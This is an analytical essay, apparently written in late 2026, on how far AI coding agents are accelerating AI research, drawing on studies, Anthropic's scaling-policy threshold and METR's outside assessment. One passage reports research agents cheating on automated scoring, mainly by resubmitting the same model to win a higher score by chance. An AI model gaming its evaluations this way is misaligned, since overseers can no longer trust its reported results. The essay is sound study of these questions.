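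The agents also responded poorly to good criticism. Their AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents then added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, even though they had more than half of their budget for AI use left. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI that can recognise bad research could help train one to do better research. However, the reviewers that rejected these papers might have rejected good ones too.

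Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same failures. Later models may do better, since Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after this study, did well in the test of research taste described earlier.

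The experiment also removed people from nearly every decision, whereas a company with fast coding tools still has its researchers. Someone who checked on the first agent after five hours could have told it to try the other two methods. The results are good evidence that engineering skill doesn't guarantee research judgement, but they don't measure how much faster a good researcher could work with agents like these.

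### When many attempts can replace taste

Agents do much better when a computer can score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also used Claude Opus 4.8, this time to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and then a separate program scored the model on three to five tests. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

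For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers covered, and it took the agents 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers each submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. But luck cannot explain most of the improvement, because on all ten problems the agents' top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents had never seen.

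The agents won without unusually original ideas. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which they had found in earlier research. They mostly tried variations and built on the ones that scored best.

When experiments use little compute, faster coding can let a company make up for mediocre ideas by trying more of them. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas succeeds, but only one in fifty of an agent's. The agent then needs fifty attempts per success on average, compared with the expert's five. If each attempt takes half an hour on one chip, the agent's fifty attempts use only 25 chip-hours. If each attempt takes a hundred chips for five days, the agent uses 600,000 chip-hours per success and the expert 60,000, so the company still needs someone who can choose which ideas to try.

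The score also has to be reliable, especially when most ideas are bad. Suppose a test passes every idea that works and, by mistake, 5% of those that don't. Out of a thousand ideas from the expert, 200 work and 40 pass by mistake, so a sixth of the ideas that pass don't work. Out of a thousand from the agent, 20 work and 49 pass by mistake, so 71% of those that pass don't work. Someone then has to check every idea that passed, which brings back the human bottleneck the score was supposed to remove.

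Agents may also exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. They also found that improvements from optimising for a single test did not carry over to others. Someone therefore has to design several good tests before the agents start, and in this study people designed them.

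The NanoGPT speedrun offers similarly good conditions for trial and error. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. In an April 2026 note, METR classified all 77 records on two scales, one for how deep each idea was and one for where it came from.

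Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and newly invented ones 1.6-fold. Multiplied together, these roughly equal the total speedup. On the other scale, shallow and moderate ideas gave a speedup of about 21-fold, while deep ideas and breakthroughs gave only about 1.5-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from work that needs competence more than originality, which is encouraging for AI. But somebody had to invent the imported ideas first, and the list of records leaves out every failed attempt.

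Official credits for four of the records name AI agents, each with a human partner. They sped up low-level code, adjusted training settings and improved how training ran across several chips. One agent also noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted rather than invented. Recent human records look much the same, though, so four examples can't show that AI has worse ideas. Nobody has published how much computing power these agents used or how often they failed. Kirgis and colleagues cite a larger automated search on the same task by the company Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents beat its human baseline.

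Much of AI research has no such score. No program can determine which problem is most worth solving, or whether an idea that works in a small model will still help in one a thousand times larger. Some bad behaviour appears only when a model works on a task for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on it because each test takes so long. No test exists for a new kind of failure until someone notices it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to check, its results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving a company confident in a wrong conclusion.

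### How much carries over to AI research

The best comparison for the GitHub exponent of 0.25 is the forecasters' first step, from coding to all research labour. Kwa uses 0.5 for this step and Greenblatt uses 0.7. The next step adds a discount for limited experiment compute, a limit most software developers don't face.

If the first step had an exponent of 0.25, a fourfold coding speedup would make research labour only 1.4 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6 for the next step, software progress would then be 1.23 times as fast, compared with 1.52 times using Kwa's exponent for the first step and 1.79 times using Greenblatt's.

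There are several reasons to think research labour gains more than this. An experiment is useful once the researcher has learned from it, even if nobody packages or releases the code. Researchers often discard the code afterwards, so they have less reason to check that it is easy to maintain. Much of the code is also new, and He and colleagues found the largest gains in new code. The flat use of new apps is even less relevant to research, since a company that finds a better training method can use it without attracting millions of customers.

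Conditions at leading AI companies favour AI coding tools at least as much as conditions at the company He and colleagues studied. Their result is an upper bound for ordinary software firms, but Anthropic or OpenAI could exceed it.

The need for review does carry over to research, where mistakes may be harder to spot. Users complain when an app has a serious bug, but a bug in an experiment may produce a plausible number that misleads a team for weeks. If AI companies have people check a smaller share of the code, as the software company did, they can keep up with the volume, but only a reliable automated reviewer would keep the error rate down.

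The largest difference between software development and AI research is how much of the work a computer can score. A software developer can use automated tests to check whether a program runs correctly, but not whether anyone wants it. AI researchers can score some of the outcomes they care about, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how well it does on a benchmark. In an early trial by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the unfinished model's score on an automated audit of the ten bad behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

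This kind of search lets faster coding produce better models with little human judgement, as long as each run takes little compute. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is improving well-defined scores and how much is open-ended research. The more of the work is improving scores, the less a shortage of research taste would limit a company's gains from faster coding.

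## Checking the multiplier against the measured pace of AI progress

If AI speeds up software progress, new models should improve faster than they used to. Benchmark scores can show whether they do, without anyone guessing how much time an engineer saves. But the multiplier compares the actual pace with the pace a company would manage without AI help, which nobody can observe. The usual substitute is the pace of earlier years, when companies also had fewer chips, fewer staff and easier problems to solve.

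### How large an effect to look for

Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 15 points a year without AI help, and half of that comes from better software. A progress multiplier of 1.5 raises the software half from 7.5 points to 11.25, so the total becomes 18.75. After six months, the best model would be less than two points ahead of where it would have been. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so an effect of this size could easily go unnoticed among a handful of releases. The multiplier would have to reach 3 to double the pace to 30 points a year.

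The 15 points a year already include the effect of steady growth in chips and staff, so these would change the slope only if they started growing faster or slower. A company that starts hiring or buying chips faster than before can speed up with no help from AI. A steady pace can also hide a speedup from AI. If ideas became so much harder to find that the pace without AI fell to 12 points a year, AI could make progress 1.25 times as fast and the chart would still show a steady 15.

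A single large discovery can also look like a faster pace. Suppose a company gains 6 points at once and then carries on at 15 points a year. Its average pace, measured from just before the jump, depends on how long we wait:

| Time since just before the jump | Points a year after a single 6-point jump | Points a year if the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39 | 30 |
| 6 months | 27 | 30 |
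| 1 year | 21 | 30 |
| 2 years | 18 | 30 |

For the first few months, the single jump looks at least as impressive as a real doubling, so telling them apart requires results from later models.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that its index began rising faster around April 2024, and the best score has since risen at a roughly steady 15 points a year. Coding agents can't have caused a change that early. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time were not conclusively above zero.

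The steady pace since then is harder to interpret. If the other causes of progress had not changed, it would mean that AI help has added little. The multiplier could still be 1.2, because if software accounts for half of progress, that would raise the pace only from 15 points a year to 16.5. AI help may also have made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Epoch's index follows the best available model from any company, so a company that speeds up affects the trend only once it releases a model that takes the lead.

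### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic has a stronger reason than most to measure its own pace of progress, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Under the version in force in April 2026, AI meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold.

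Anthropic uses the overall pace of progress to rule out that the threshold has been reached, reasoning that if progress hasn't accelerated at all, AI can't have accelerated it. This is reasonable for a doubling, though it would miss AI help that only offset a slowdown.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, called the Anthropic ECI or AECI. A statistical model jointly estimates the ability of about 300 AI models and the difficulty of hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they took mostly different tests. Anthropic then kept only its own models that set a new high score, fitted one straight line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

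The pace rose by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Starting it at Claude Opus 4.5 raised the pace from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. Starting it at Claude Opus 4.6 raised the pace from 15.7 to 67.4, but that line covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is too short to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

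Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI was the reason. It cited the modest speedup it had calculated from its staff's fourfold productivity figure, and early claims of AI discoveries that proved smaller on inspection. It also interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and concluded that they had made them without significant help from the AI of the time. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details, so outsiders can't check them.

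Anthropic also argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview itself will contribute to its successors. That is correct, but it also means the test always comes late, because a model's contribution appears in benchmark scores only after the company has used the model to build the next one.

Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored close to the earlier trend. In its system card, Anthropic fitted a line rising 13.6 points a year to eight earlier models. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for less than two months, so its help could have had very little effect on Opus 4.7's score. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope calculation because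 it scored lower than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's conclusion did not change over the summer. In July it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In September, assessing Claude Opus 5.5, it wrote that its internal measures did not show a *sustained* twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This does not rule out a smaller acceleration, or one too recent to count as sustained.

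### An outside investigation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the closest anyone outside an AI company has come to measuring the multiplier. During an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR had access to internal test scores and interviewed staff. Its best guess is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

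The main evidence is again the AECI. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

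Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI help accounts for about 80% of the speedup. That figure lets us work backwards to a multiplier. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI help would have been 1.2 times the old one. The overall speedup from AI is then 2/1.2, or 1.67. Assuming that software accounts for two thirds of progress and that Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour is right, the rest follows:

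| Pace compared with the earlier period | Overall speedup from AI | Progress multiplier | Labour speedup required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 times | 1.67 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 times | 2.14 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

These figures are slightly low because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. Even without correcting for this, the middle row is well above the overall speedup of 1.15 to 1.2 that Greenblatt estimated in April. The bottom of METR's range is close to his estimate, so both estimates could be right if AI's help grew a little over the summer.

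In informal polls, which METR considered unreliable, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold labour speedup makes overall progress 2.9 times as fast, well above the 1.67 in the table. Part of the difference is due to delay, since that model had barely begun to help with its successors. But the same staff had reported about half as large a gain from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and a sixfold labour speedup would give 2.1, still above the table's figure.

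The 80% is also a judgement, and outsiders can't check how it was reached. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists what is missing, including estimates of how much AI speeds up training work and the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. That breakdown is needed to convert a change in pace into a progress multiplier.

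METR allows that new data, a research breakthrough or a wave of hiring may have started the acceleration, but argues that none of them explains why it lasted. This is a good argument against a breakthrough, because the effect of one jump on the average fades. It is weaker against hiring, because a company that keeps adding researchers faster than it used to could sustain a higher pace for some time. Xataka also reports that METR's researchers did not all agree about how much hiring had contributed.

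Anthropic's view is close to METR's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that revealing what was driving the speedup would help other companies go faster too, and he promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis.

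### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

Anthropic had meanwhile changed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July wording. Anthropic must observe *or expect* that capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also *plausibly* be the automation of research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought, based on its findings, that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

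Within days, Anthropic partly agreed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

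As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But the declaration is a forecast, not measured evidence of a doubling. On METR's central figures, AI alone had made progress about 1.67 times as fast. That meets the test if AI has to account for only most of the doubling, but not if it has to account for all of it.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Before the METR report, a reader of public scores could reasonably have concluded that the pace of AI progress had not changed in any lasting way. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026 that AI capability had risen but was not improving any faster. He had also converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump, though his chart's score for Claude 3 Opus, an older model, did not match Epoch's.

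Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed the opposite the same month in an essay calling for slower development. According to Xataka's paraphrase, he attributed recent progress mainly to AI helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei could know about models that Naam could not see.

The unreleased models matter a lot to the argument. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the released models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He reports that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model, and that including the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9.

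A single jump no longer fits METR's estimate well. If Anthropic had gained 5.8 points once, on top of a trend of 13.6 points a year, its average pace over the following year would have been roughly 1.4 times the old one. METR's estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval that starts at 1.5. Naam's reading could still be right if there were two or three separate jumps, but a company that makes a jump every few months is, for practical purposes, improving faster.

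The evidence now favours Amodei on the rate of progress at Anthropic. It doesn't show that the whole industry has sped up, and the steady trend in Epoch's index gives some reason to doubt that it has. AI agents also do best on work that a computer can score, so their help could make benchmark scores rise twice as fast without doubling progress in skills that are hard to test.

### Shares of work and spending on agents

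Companies also publish figures on how much they use AI, and some of these have risen quickly. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

The speedup from that share depends on what happened to the people who used to do the work. In the simplest case, Claude took over 26% of a fixed list of tasks, needed no supervision, and left staff free to do the rest. The same staff then get through the list 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. In Kwa's simple timelines model, where labour has an exponent of about 0.21, that makes software progress only 1.07 times as fast.

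The true effect could be larger, because Claude may speed up much of the other 74% without leading it, and the index would not count that. It could also be smaller, because if staff keep doing all their old work and Claude adds a third as much again in projects of no real value, Claude leads 25% of the work but research goes no faster. The rapid rise is strong evidence that staff trust Claude with more than they did in February, but much weaker evidence about the pace of research.

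OpenAI's measures raise a similar problem. Its September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, charts the daily cost of the median researcher's coding agents (reproduced in Willison 2026). The cost was near zero in February, about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise after July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

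At $600 a day, an agent budget comes to about $150,000 per researcher over a year of 250 working days. If researchers spend sensibly, the agents' work is worth at least that much to OpenAI. But a research team's people and chips are so expensive that agents could easily be worth this much while making the team only modestly faster. Spending can also rise because newer models cost more to run, or because people leave agents working overnight on ideas that probably won't succeed.

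Cunningham and colleagues cite another OpenAI figure, from July 2026, showing that the share of research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold over six months. The share must have started below 1%. If it went from 0.1% to 10%, OpenAI was giving up about a tenth of its experiment compute to run the agents. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on compute, that would slow software progress by about 5%, so the agents would have to speed it up by more than that to be worth running. The formulas in earlier sections mostly ignore the compute that AI labour uses.

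### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's help would be enough to keep progress accelerating even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. This condition differs from Anthropic's, because AI could double the pace of progress once without causing any further acceleration.

Their argument follows a loop. A more capable model increases research effort, more effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce a more capable model. The acceleration sustains itself if

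(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1, and 10% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient. For the last factor they use 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when training compute grows 2.7-fold, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

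With those inputs, the loop just sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, upgrading from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that figure directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use the staff poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code, when AI added roughly nothing to productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, each point has raised it by (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. One extra point then leads to 9% more research effort and, in time, to 0.56 points of further progress. That leads to another 0.32 points, and each later round is smaller still, so in this calculation the original point eventually becomes about 2.3 points.

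The 9% estimate is probably too high. The fourfold figure is an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, each point is worth about 5% instead. The calculation also combines a poll about Mythos Preview with a different model's score.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the same quantity, from the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI. They use an earlier estimate that one ECI point is worth as much as 15 to 30% more AI workers. If running AI takes a tenth of the budget, a point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. For a point to raise it by 15%, running AI would have to take at least half of the budget. The estimate of 15 to 30% comes from a 2023 study of much weaker models, but the result suggests that the loop was further from sustaining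 itself than the poll implies.

However, whether the loop is too weak depends on the assumed return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year, rather than threefold. If research effort still triples each year, the return is 2.1 instead of 1, and each point needs to raise effort by only 7%. The 9% from the poll would then be enough, but the 5% would not. Faster growth in research effort, such as OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of compute for coding, would lower the return again.

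The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the gain was almost certainly uneven. If the last 8 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

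A strong loop could still stop early. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit for work on separate parts of a system. If low-level code already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. By Amdahl's law, perfecting a process that takes half the compute can at most double overall efficiency. They call the result a growth spurt, which lasts until the part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

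METR looked for bottlenecks of this kind at Anthropic and found no significant ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, which changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too. Two of the economists behind the loop calculation had reached a similar position in a July note for METR (2026). They called their numbers very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration, because none of the reasons to expect it to fizzle out was overwhelming.
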